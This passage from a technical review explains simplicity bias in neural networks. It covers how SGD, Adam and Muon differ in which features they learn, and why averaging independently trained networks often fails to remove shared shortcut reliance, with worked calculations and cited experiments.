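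A fading error signal doesn't slow sign-based updates either, because they ignore its size. The weak feature's weight takes four times as many steps to reach 4.6 as the margin did. Gradient descent would need a training time of about 10¹⁹ to reach the same weight. The two methods also approach different solutions. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that Adam steers a linear model on separable data towards the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. In this example, that solution is (0.25, 0.25), while gradient descent approaches (0.3, 0.1).

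Muon changes nothing here because every input is a multiple of (3, 1), so the gradient matrix contains only one direction and there are no differences between directions to even out. Muon can balance two features only if they vary separately across the training examples.

### Adam and the bent boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent and sign-based updates can learn different rules with the same network and data. The data resemble a linear feature next to a 3-slab, but with soft-edged clusters instead of sharp stretches. In one of their examples, negative examples cluster around (−0.375, 0) and positive ones around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate, x₁, separates the classes fairly well by itself, while the second, x₂, helps only through its distance from zero. The best boundary is close to the bent line 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0.

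They prove in their first theorem that gradient descent with very small steps turns every hidden unit towards the first axis. The network then outputs a multiple of x₁, so its boundary is a straight line. The cause is similar to the one in Shah and colleagues' theorem, where the updates to the slab's weight almost cancelled out.

Sign-based updates magnify that tiny remainder because they keep its sign and discard its size. In the second theorem, the units that count towards the positive class end up pointing along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the sign of their starting weight for x₂. In the units that count towards the negative class, the weight for x₂ alternately rises and falls without making progress, so these units end up pointing along (−1, 0). Adding up the units of a wide network gives the boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which is close to the best one. By a third theorem, this bent boundary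 makes fewer errors than the straight one over a range of cluster shapes.

The first two theorems assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss equal to minus the margin. Under that loss the error signal never fades, so gradient starvation can't explain the neglect that the first theorem describes. That neglect comes entirely from the directions of the updates.

The contrast is less sharp in a noise-free version, where each cluster shrinks to a point. With the same proportions, the formulas imply that gradient descent leaves about 15% of the units using x₂, while sign-based updates and a long-memory form of Adam leave about 30%. In experiments with the ordinary logistic loss, Adam was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent on new data from the same clusters.

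### SGD against Adam on data with spurious features

The differences were larger on data where a spurious feature misleads the network on some groups. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Vasudeva and colleagues report, with the spread over five runs for the first dataset and four for the others. In the first dataset, the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

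| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits joined to photographs | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gaps are smaller than the spread between runs, so they aren't evidence that Adam is better. Puli and colleagues made a much larger difference on CelebA by tuning ordinary training. Adam shows a clear gain on the joined images, but its 14% accuracy is still far below chance. When the digit and photograph disagreed, the networks trained with Adam mostly followed the digit.

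The gaps on the two language datasets are large but harder to interpret. In both tests, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, and tried two learning rates for Adam but only one for SGD. Adam generally trains transformers better than SGD does, so some of the gap could reflect how well SGD trained the network overall rather than its bias toward a particular feature.

An artificial task gives cleaner evidence. Each input had 50 values, all either +1 or −1. A rule involving eight of the values always gave the label, and one other value matched the label 90% of the time. SGD reached 89.6% accuracy and Adam 97.9%. The networks trained with Adam learned to use the single value early, then relied on it less as they learned the full rule. But much of SGD's shortfall depended on how the starting weights were set. With three other ways of setting them, SGD scored between 95.0% and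 96.1%, and Adam's lead shrank from about eight points to between two and three.

### Why didn't Adam help on the slab data?

Shah and colleagues had found no such advantage. They trained two-layer networks with four activation functions on two slab datasets, using SGD, Adam and RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. In all 24 combinations, shuffling the simplest feature reduced AUC to chance, between 0.495 and 0.502.

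One difference between the set-ups is how the features reach the network. Sign-based updates treat each input number separately, so their effect depends on what those numbers are. Let a = 3y and b = y be the strong and weak numbers of the worked example, and suppose the model receives their difference, 2y, and their sum, 4y, instead. The change loses no information. Sign-based updates again give both inputs the same weight w, and the logit becomes

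w(a − b) + w(a + b) = 2wa.

The weak feature has cancelled out completely, which is worse than under gradient descent, where the ratio stays at three to one in either form.

In the cluster data, the two informative numbers are separate inputs, and in the joined images, the digit and the photograph occupy separate pixels. Shah and colleagues' rotated slab data instead mix every feature into every input number. The linear feature has by far the largest gradient at the start, so after this mixing it would determine most of the signs. Running Adam on the same slabs without the rotation would test this explanation, but neither paper reports that experiment.

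The studies also differ in how reliably the simple feature predicts the label. Shah and colleagues' simplest feature was always right, while most of the later benchmarks contain examples that contradict the shortcut. When Vasudeva and colleagues raised the digit's agreement with the label from 95% to 99%, Adam's predictions on the joined images were almost as biased as SGD's, with worst-group accuracy of 0.2% for Adam and zero for SGD.

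However, networks trained with Adam do not always fail when the training data contain a perfect shortcut. In another of their tests, images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. After the researchers swapped the colours, a network trained with SGD got 66.6% of the test images right, and one trained with Adam got 86%. They stopped training at a loss of 0.005, not much lower than the 0.01 that Shah and colleagues used, so the stopping point probably explains little. The patch and the digit occupied separate pixels, which fits the explanation based on rotation.

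Noise in the gradients may also matter. A sign-based update can magnify a tiny gradient only if the gradient's sign is reliable, and a small batch can easily flip that sign. On the cluster data, Adam's boundary was straighter with batches of 50 than with the full training set, but still more bent than SGD's. Shah and colleagues used batches of 256.

### When learning features evenly is a disadvantage

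*To Use or not to Use Muon* challenges the idea that an optimiser with less simplicity bias handles spurious features better. Its theory extends Saxe and colleagues' analysis of linear networks, in which gradient descent learns the strongest modes first. Under a simplified Muon, all modes grow together as t², and each stops when it reaches its strength k, at time √k. With strengths of 3 and 1, the weak mode is learned first, at time 1, and the strong one at about 1.73.

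In the paper's digit images, the spurious pixel sat at a different position for each digit. When test images had the pixel in another digit's position, at the default brightness, the convolutional network trained with SGD mostly predicted the digit shown, while the one trained with Muon mostly predicted the digit that matched the pixel. Both networks had the same architecture and training images, so the difference came from the optimiser.

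The theory suggests why SGD does better when the pixel is faint and Muon does better when it is bright. SGD first learns whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns both from the start. The same performance pattern appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

Adam also did worse than SGD at the default brightness, contrary to what Vasudeva and colleagues' results suggest. The two findings are compatible if the spurious feature in their benchmarks was stronger than a single lit pixel. The brightness comparison calls for some caution because it uses the best accuracy each network reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires test images without the misleading pixel.

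Learning in order of strength can also help a network find structure that several tasks share. In another test from the same paper, a linear network translated between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all following one underlying rule. The network trained on 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, it also produced the right outputs for the other 35, while with the simplified Muon it memorised the 14. A small transformer showed the same contrast on number sequences, but SGD also failed to generalise when the transformer was trained with a different loss function, or had layer normalisation or the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers contain.

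### Dividing the explanation

The architecture best explains why trained networks compute smooth, compressible functions. Networks with random weights already compute such functions, a search without gradients finds ones that generalise, and both results disappear when the architecture is not biased toward low frequencies. This part of the bias is also the most clearly responsible for good generalisation.

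The architecture is less useful for predicting which of several learnable features a network will use. A convolutional network can easily learn to detect a lit pixel or recognise a digit, and the choice of optimiser decided which it used in that experiment. Shah and colleagues' ReLU networks easily learned the slabs once the linear feature was removed, so the architecture doesn't explain why they had ignored the slabs completely. The order in which a network learns features, and how much error remains when it learns the slower ones, depend on the update rule and the data.

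The bias also appears with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Adam and RMSProp did not reduce the neglect of harder features on the slab data, and Adam barely reduced it on the joined images when the digit predicted the label 99% of the time. Changing the optimiser changes which features are easy to learn, but it adds no incentive to learn a second feature when the first already predicts nearly every label.

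## Why does averaging independently trained networks not remove the bias?

Averaging several networks reduces the error that varies between random starts, but not the error they all share. If nearly every network identifies cows by the grass, so does their average. An ensemble can still combine several features when they are about equally easy to learn, because chance then determines which one each network learns.

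### What averaging removes

Take one test input with target value t, and keep the training data fixed. Across many networks that differ only in their random start, let μ be the average output for this input and σ² the variance of the outputs. An ensemble of M independently trained networks then has an expected squared error of

(t − μ)² + σ²/M.

Each network's output is μ plus its own deviation. The deviations have mean zero, and because the networks are initialized independently, averaging M deviations divides their variance by M. But μ is common to all the networks, so adding members doesn't change the first term.

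In this hypothetical example, each network outputs the probability that an image shows a cow. Every input image does show a cow, so the target is 1. The networks' outputs average 0.1 for a cow on a beach and 0.9 for a cow on grass, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases.

| Networks averaged | Expected error, cow on a beach | Expected error, cow on grass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
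| 5 | 0.818 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.814 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Averaging ten networks reduces the error by 72% on the ordinary photograph but by only 4% on the shifted one. An ensemble can therefore do much better than a single network on a standard test set while giving almost the same wrong answers under distribution shift.

Averaging never increases the expected squared error, but it can reduce accuracy. If each network independently has a 70% chance of classifying an image correctly, a majority vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the vote is right only 8% of the time.

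In the one-layer example with inputs (3y, y), gradient descent always moves the weights in the direction (3, 1), wherever they start. If they start at small random values centred on zero and training stops at a margin of 4.6, individual models end with different weights. Their average is (1.38, 0.46), the same weights a single model reaches when it starts from zero. Averaging cancels the random differences between models but leaves their shared reliance on the strong feature unchanged.

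### What the random starts have in common

Some of the bias comes from the dataset, which every member shares. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features that account for the most variance in the raw data. Its example uses coloured digits whose colour matches the label 90% of the time. The difference between red and green images accounted for about 25% of the pixel variance, and the two directions of greatest variance mostly captured colour. These measurements depend only on the data, so changing a network's random seed doesn't affect them.

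Training also gives the members of an ensemble more in common. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves that when a two-layer network starts from small weights, its units soon cluster around a few directions. These directions do not depend on the number of hidden units, so widening the network does not add new ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent favours a shortcut in a task built around an exclusive-or rule. The proof covers nonlinear networks rather than the fixed features of kernel theory. Shah and colleagues' theorem about the linear feature and the 3-slab holds with high probability over the random starting weights, so under its conditions it applies to almost every member of an ensemble.

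### How likely is an exception?

A rare start might still lead to the harder feature. Suppose 1% of starts do so, and the others lead to the shortcut. In the report author's own calculation, the chance that an ensemble of M networks includes at least one exception is

1 − 0.99^M.

For ten networks this is 9.6%. Reaching 95% takes 299 networks.

Even then, the exception has little effect on the average. For the cow on the beach, a shape network outputs a logit of +3 and a background network −3, as in the earlier example. With one shape network among ten, the average probability of "cow" is 0.14. With three among 299, about the expected number, it is 0.06. A larger ensemble is more likely to contain an exception, but the expected share of exceptions stays at 1%.

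In the error formula, this rare success counts as variance, which averaging removes. The exceptional network is useful only if someone can identify it and use it alone. Teney and colleagues train a collection of models and push each towards different patterns, rather than relying on luck.

### Two ensemble experiments by Shah and colleagues

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on one dataset where all the features were equally simple and another where one feature was much simpler than the rest. They chose training sets on which single networks overfit but still scored well above chance, which left room for averaging to help.

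In the first dataset, every feature was a 5-slab that predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained from different random initializations relied on different features, and each reached about 75% test accuracy. Ensembles of five networks raised accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points, and ensembles of ten raised it by roughly 20.

The second dataset combined a noisy linear feature with many perfect 7-slabs. Every network relied on the linear feature and scored 75% accuracy, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 75% as well. Averaging did not improve accuracy because the networks misclassified the same examples.

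The table compares these results with the report author's calculation for networks that are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors. In that calculation, a majority vote gives the ensemble's answer, and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Networks | Independent errors (calculated) | Equally simple 5-slabs | Noisy linear feature and 7-slabs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | about 75% | 75% |
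| 5 | 90% | about 90% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | about 95% | 75% |

The gains on the 5-slabs were about as large as independent errors would produce. On the other dataset, averaging the ten networks worked no better than using one.

In this experiment, the linear feature was uninformative in half the examples, compared with a tenth in the earlier single-network test, so a classifier using only that feature could reach at most 75% accuracy instead of 95%. The networks had already reached the 75% limit. The sign of the linear feature is random in an uninformative example, but it is the same for every network, so the networks that relied on it made the same mistakes.

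The comparison is weakened because the two datasets differ in slab difficulty as well as in whether a simpler feature is present. Shah and colleagues had shown that networks can learn 7-slabs from 40,000 examples, but the ensemble experiment has no control showing that they can do so from its training set. These ensembles failed to combine different features, but we can't tell from the results how much of the failure came from the simpler feature and how much from a shortage of data.

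### The multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) make the strongest theoretical case for ensembles in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They argue that many images contain several "views", features that are each enough to identify the class, and that networks with different random initial weights learn different views.

Suppose a car can be recognised by its wheels or its headlights. Of the car images, 80% show both, 10% show only the wheels, and 10% show only the headlights. A network that learns the wheels first classifies 90% of the cars correctly, and the error signal from those images fades. The remaining images are too few for it to learn the headlights, so it memorises them from incidental noise. It ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy.

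The network neglects the headlights for much the same reason as in gradient starvation. But here the random initialization determines which of the two features the network learns, and each is equally likely. The probability that all M networks learn the same feature is 2^(1 − M), or about 6% for five networks and 0.2% for ten, so the average of several networks very likely uses both features.

The formal version makes these assumptions:

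- There are many classes, each with two features of its own, and all the features are at right angles to one another.
- An image consists of many patches. Each feature present occupies only a few of them, and the rest contain noise.
- Most images contain both features of their class at substantial strength. A small fraction μ contains one at full strength and the other only faintly.
- Features of other classes may also appear, but more weakly.
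- The labels contain no errors.
- The networks are two-layer convolutional networks with a smoothed version of ReLU, trained by gradient descent.

With high probability, a single network fits the training set perfectly but misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new examples. It fails on about half of the images that show only one feature clearly. Averaging enough networks reduces the error to at most 0.001μ. The number of networks needed grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of classes.

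Allen-Zhu and Li support the theory with experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Ten ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy individually, and their ensemble reached 76.9%. When they trained the sum of ten networks as one large model, it reached only 68.9%, so the ensemble's benefit did not come from size. A plausible explanation is gradient starvation, because networks trained together share one error signal, which fades for all of them once some have learned enough, while networks trained separately each have their own.

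In another test, a single ResNet-34 trained to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities, a method known as knowledge distillation, reached 73.7% accuracy, about two points better than networks trained in the ordinary way. According to the theory, the ensemble's probabilities contain faint evidence of features that the correct labels alone don't push a network to learn. For example, the ensemble might assign a small probability of "cat" to a photograph of a car whose headlights look slightly like cat's eyes, and a network has to detect the resemblance to match that probability.

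The benefit of averaging also depends on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li generated random inputs from normal distributions, labelled them with another network, and trained ensembles on this data. Averaging gave little or no improvement, even though the networks started from different random weights. Different starting weights therefore help only if the data contain different features for the networks to learn.

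### How equal must the features be?

The theory and Shah and colleagues' first experiment agree because each uses a dataset with several features that are about equally easy to learn, so chance determines which ones a network learns. In the second experiment, the choice is between a linear feature and 7-slabs, and chance has almost no influence on it.

But Allen-Zhu and Li prove that even when one feature is consistently stronger than the other, the random initialization can reverse the order in which a network learns them. The important question is how large the difference in strength can be before reversals become too rare to matter.

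A simplified version of their model gives a rough answer. The calculation is the report author's own. For small inputs, their activation function grows as the fourth power of the input. While the error signal is still at full strength, a small weight w on a feature of strength k grows at a rate proportional to k⁴w³. Starting from w₀, it takes off after a time proportional to

1 / (k⁴w₀²).

The feature with the larger k²w₀ therefore wins, where w₀ is the largest starting weight any unit has on that feature. The table assumes ten units per class and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution.

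| Strength of the stronger feature relative to the weaker | Chance that one network learns the weaker feature | Chance that at least one of ten networks does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 times | 26% | 95% |
| 2 times | 1.8% | 16% |
| 3 times | 0.4% | 4% |

An ensemble of ten networks will usually learn both features if one is 20% stronger than the other, but not if it is twice as strong. Wider networks are less likely to learn the weaker feature, because the largest of many random starting weights varies less than the largest of a few. With 100 units per class, a network would almost never learn the weaker feature if the other were twice as strong.

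The two accounts therefore differ mostly because some features are easier to learn than others. The calculation leaves out noise and later training, and it compares features that differ only in strength. A linear feature and a 7-slab also differ in the shape of their boundaries, so these ratios don't show how often a network would learn a slab first.

### When features are missing and when they mislead

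Even an ensemble that uses both features may fail under distribution shift. In the multi-view theory, the difficult images lack a feature. If only the headlights are visible, a network that detects wheels produces a logit close to zero for "car" and contributes little to the average, so even one network in ten that detects headlights can be enough to identify the car.

For the cow on the beach, the background is present and points to the wrong answer. The nine background networks each contribute −3, and the single shape network contributes +3. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems concern new images from the same distribution as the training set, so they don't cover this situation.

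*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows that averaging can sometimes help with misleading features too. In one example, a model must distinguish camels, cows and dogs. In training, each animal has its own kind of background and fur. One network uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. The test image shows a dog with brown fur, like the camels in training, standing on grass, like the cows.

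| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two networks can both be wrong while their average is right if their misleading features support different wrong classes. This can't happen with only two classes, because if every network's logit has the wrong sign, so does their average.

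Lin and colleagues' theory extends the example to many features. In one case, two models each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no overlap between them. In the test data, each spurious feature has a probability p of losing its link to the label and taking a random value. A single model's accuracy is

1 − p³/9,

and the ensemble's is

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729.

At p = 0.9, these formulas give 91.9% and 97.3%. The ensemble does better because more spurious features must point to the same wrong class before it fails. But the theory assumes that the models have learned different features and does not explain why they would. If their features overlap completely, the general formula gives no gain.

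The researchers also tested this with handwritten digits. They added 32 colour patches to each image, all of which matched the label in training, and trained two networks from different random starts. The two learned different subsets of the patches. When the test patches matched the label 30% of the time, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. When the patches matched 10% of the time, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and their ensemble scored 29.3%. In a version with only one spurious colour, both networks learned it and averaging them helped little.

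The ensemble in this experiment improved by combining more shortcuts, not by using the digit's shape. This makes it less vulnerable when shortcuts fail separately, but not when they all fail together. For example, a waterbird photographed against a land background would mislead every member that relied on the background, whether it used the colour of the ground or the outline of the trees.

### Resampling, mixed architectures and boosting

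Allen-Zhu and Li point out that most earlier theories of ensembles deal with methods that change more than the random initialization. These methods could in principle alter what the members share.

Bagging trains each network on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. In the cow and camel photographs, every cow in every sample is still on grass, so the rules that fit the full training set also fit each sample.

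When the data contain exceptions, bagging changes their number only slightly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 waterbird images show the bird over land. A resampled set of 1,000 will usually contain between 36 and 64 such images, so the background still agrees with the label in about 94% to 96% of cases. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a spurious feature of strength 2 is learned faster at first than a core feature of strength 1 whenever agreement exceeds 75%. Random resampling would essentially never lower agreement that far. Bagging makes the networks more varied, but each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images. Each network therefore trains on around 32 different exceptions instead of 50, which gives it less evidence that could correct the bias.

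Mixing architectures could help more, because different architectures may find different features easy. The fully connected network in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment separated stars from moons by location, a rule that a convolutional network could not have used. However, architecture often makes little difference. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on slab data and joined images, every architecture they tried relied on the simplest feature. Teney and colleagues claim that the architecture, like the random seed, has no effect on the simplicity bias, but the experiment with stars and moons suggests that this is not always true.

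Even if one architecture learns the harder feature, the average prediction may still follow the easier one. With one shape network and four background networks, the average probability of "cow" for the beach photograph is 0.23. Giving the shape network more weight would raise that probability, but the training data provide no reason to do so when both rules fit perfectly.

Boosting changes the argument most, because later members depend on the mistakes of earlier ones. AdaBoost, a standard version, gives more weight to the examples that the previous model misclassified. Suppose the first model uses only the background and is wrong on 5% of the training images. AdaBoost then raises those images to half of the total weight. The background no longer helps predict the label in the reweighted data, so the next model has to use the bird or memorise the exceptions.

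Giving more weight to the examples that the previous network misclassified works only if the shortcut leads to some mistakes on the training data. In the cow and camel photographs, the background classifier makes none, so the example weights stay equal and the next network trains on the same data. Large networks cause a similar problem even when the shortcut has exceptions, because they often memorise the exceptions and reach 100% training accuracy. Preventing this would require restricting the first network, for example by early stopping.

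The final vote also gives more weight to models with fewer mistakes. AdaBoost gives a model with error rate ε a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.47 for the background model. A second model that uses the bird and is wrong on 10% of the reweighted data gets a weight of 1.10, so the background model's prediction wins whenever the two disagree. A third model that also uses the bird would be needed to outvote it.

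Morwani and colleagues train each successive model on features that the earlier models did not use. This does not depend on the earlier models' mistakes, so it can continue after the first model has classified every training example correctly. They treat simplicity bias as reliance on a small number of directions in the input, and find it in networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Their ensembles were much more robust to random noise added to the input. That is an easier test than the cow on the beach, because random noise does not systematically point to the wrong label.

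## How much do independently trained models differ on real tasks?

Networks trained from different random starts often give different answers on real tasks, but their mistakes overlap far more than they would if they were unrelated. It is harder to establish whether the networks also rely on the same features. Researchers knew every feature in the constructed datasets and could shuffle each one, but nobody has a full list of the features in ordinary photographs or sentences, so most studies compare the models' answers instead.

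### Three ways to measure similarity

The disagreement rate is the fraction of inputs on which two models give different labels. Accuracy limits this rate. If two models are each right 90% of the time, they are both right on at least 80% of inputs, so they can disagree on at most 20%, whatever features they use. The table gives the corresponding figures for ten classes. The last column is calculated assuming that the two models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

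| Accuracy of each model | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with unrelated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 28% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 98% |

Two accurate models agree on most inputs, even if they have no feature in common, because both usually give the correct label. For example, a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels by shape and one that uses the background agree on every ordinary test photograph.

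Error consistency corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the fraction of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong. For accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected fraction is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Two models with 90% accuracy have an expected value of 0.82. If the observed value is 0.91, then k is 0.5, halfway between unrelated errors and errors on exactly the same inputs.

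This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that always give different wrong answers get a perfect score of 1. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the models' probabilities, so a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split no longer count as opposite answers.

Other methods compare the networks' internals. Comparing weights directly is unreliable, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Researchers can instead compare the units' activations, or feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another and see whether the combination still works. But a network may represent a feature without using it, so similar internal representations don't prove that two networks follow the same rule.

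### Random starts compared with a better single network

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and checked their main results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared separately trained networks with variants of a single trained network, made by switching off random units or shifting the weights. The variants' weights were sometimes far from the original network's, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. At similar accuracy, predictions differed much more between networks trained from separate random starts, and this contrast was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks.

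Separate runs also differed more than snapshots of a single run on unfamiliar images. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, the divergence between predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for snapshots of a single run.

Even so, the separate runs were not independent. If two ten-class models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and unrelated errors, they disagree on a fraction

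a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁) + (8/9)(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of inputs, or 18.9% when both are 90% accurate. Fort and colleagues report that their networks fell short of this limit. Some of the disagreement may also have little to do with features. On a GPU, whose arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable, two runs with the same starting weights and the same batches still ended with different predictions.

If separate training runs learned different explanations, their ensemble should handle distribution shift unusually well. Ensembles do usually beat their own members on shifted data, but so do single networks that perform better than those members on ordinary test data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on ordinary test data.

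Abe and colleagues collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks, covering 32 architectures, and 78 ImageNet networks. They plotted each network's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted images, which included newly collected test sets, images of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images. The single networks lay close to a straight line, so ordinary accuracy largely predicted shifted accuracy. They then trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and averaged the predictions of four networks at a time. These ensembles followed the same line. Trend lines fitted separately to ensembles and single networks had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed architectures showed no extra robustness either.

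Averaging several networks and widening a single network mostly helped on the same images. Abe and colleagues compared four averaged ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed almost equally well overall. For each image, they calculated how much each approach improved on a single ResNet-18. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

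These results count against the idea that ordinary ensembles are robust because they hold several explanations. They are weaker evidence about simplicity bias, because a blurred photograph, or a new photograph of a dog, doesn't reverse a correlation the way the cow on the beach does. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still attributes the success of ensembles to the distinct solutions that Fort and colleagues described, though it mentions Abe and colleagues' work as a caution.

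### Networks that match on ordinary tests and diverge on others

A stress test uses inputs chosen so that rules that score the same on ordinary test data give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with the same scores on ordinary data can behave differently on stress tests, even when only the random seed differs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, always from the same pretrained weights. They varied only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

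On ordinary MultiNLI data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. If their errors were unrelated, two networks with 84% accuracy would agree on about 72% of examples (0.84² + 0.16²/2), so the networks shared most of their mistakes. Treating each predicted label as certain gives a similarity of about 0.75 on Goel and colleagues' measure.

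McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the networks' accuracy on five kinds of pair that this shortcut gets wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

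| Kind of sentence pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The difference between 0% and 66% on swapped sentences does not show up in the ordinary test scores. But the mean is below 50% in every row, so an ensemble of these networks would usually give the shortcut's answer.

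### A choice between features, or noise around one choice?

Random variation in individual answers can't explain a spread this wide. If every network had the same 19% chance of being right on each swapped pair, independently of the others, the networks' scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points on a test of only 100 pairs, and less on a longer one. The observed standard deviation was 17 points.

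Independently trained models can differ less on ordinary test data than their test scores suggest. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of BERT-base fine-tuned on a paraphrase task. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of their underlying accuracy was only 0.21 points. By that estimate, about 7% of the variance in test scores reflected real differences between the runs, and the rest came from the particular test examples. Runs in the top 15% on validation data did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

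For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation was real. The paper presents this as a case of unstable fine-tuning, in which some runs may train badly. A real difference in accuracy between runs therefore does not by itself show that they use different features.

There is more specific evidence that McCoy and colleagues' networks learned distinct strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that makes some use of syntax and another that treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that these groups occupy separate basins, or low-loss regions of weight space. The division into basins nearly matches the division by HANS score. Without that match, separate basins would prove little, since straight paths between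 networks trained from ordinary random starts also cross regions of high loss.

McCoy and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which researchers trained 100 networks of each of six types on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. In some types, every network generalised the same way, while in others some networks strongly favoured one rule and the rest strongly favoured the other. Chance can therefore determine which rule a network favours, but the architecture affects whether it does.

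Chance differences among the BERT networks were limited. None scored above 4% on passives. HANS also tests a second shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its own words. This assumption fails for "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced". All the networks followed this shortcut, scoring between 1% and 14% on pairs that defeat it, though they differed in how far they followed word overlap.

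### When the shortcut becomes harder

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, varied how hard a shortcut was to learn. This is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study. Each image showed a black handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each digit had its own set of N background photographs, so the background always identified the label. With a larger N, a network had to memorise more photographs to use the shortcut, but the background stayed equally predictive.

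For the main test, Hidayat reassigned the sets of backgrounds among the digits. The table gives accuracy for small convolutional networks, averaged over 20 runs. The cross-entropy row was calculated from the differences the thesis reports between the two losses.

| Training loss | Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
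| Squared error | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 8 | 38.2% | 37.3% |

With squared error, averaging helped most when the shortcut was moderately hard to learn. The gain at eight backgrounds per digit was 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). With fewer backgrounds, nearly all the networks followed the shortcut, and with 32 or more, a single network already scored above 91%. This fits the earlier estimate that random starts reverse the order of learning only when two features are about equally easy to learn.

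Averaging helped much less with cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss and the more usual choice for classifiers. The largest gain was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit. How much ensembles helped in this experiment therefore depended on both the loss and the difficulty of the shortcut.

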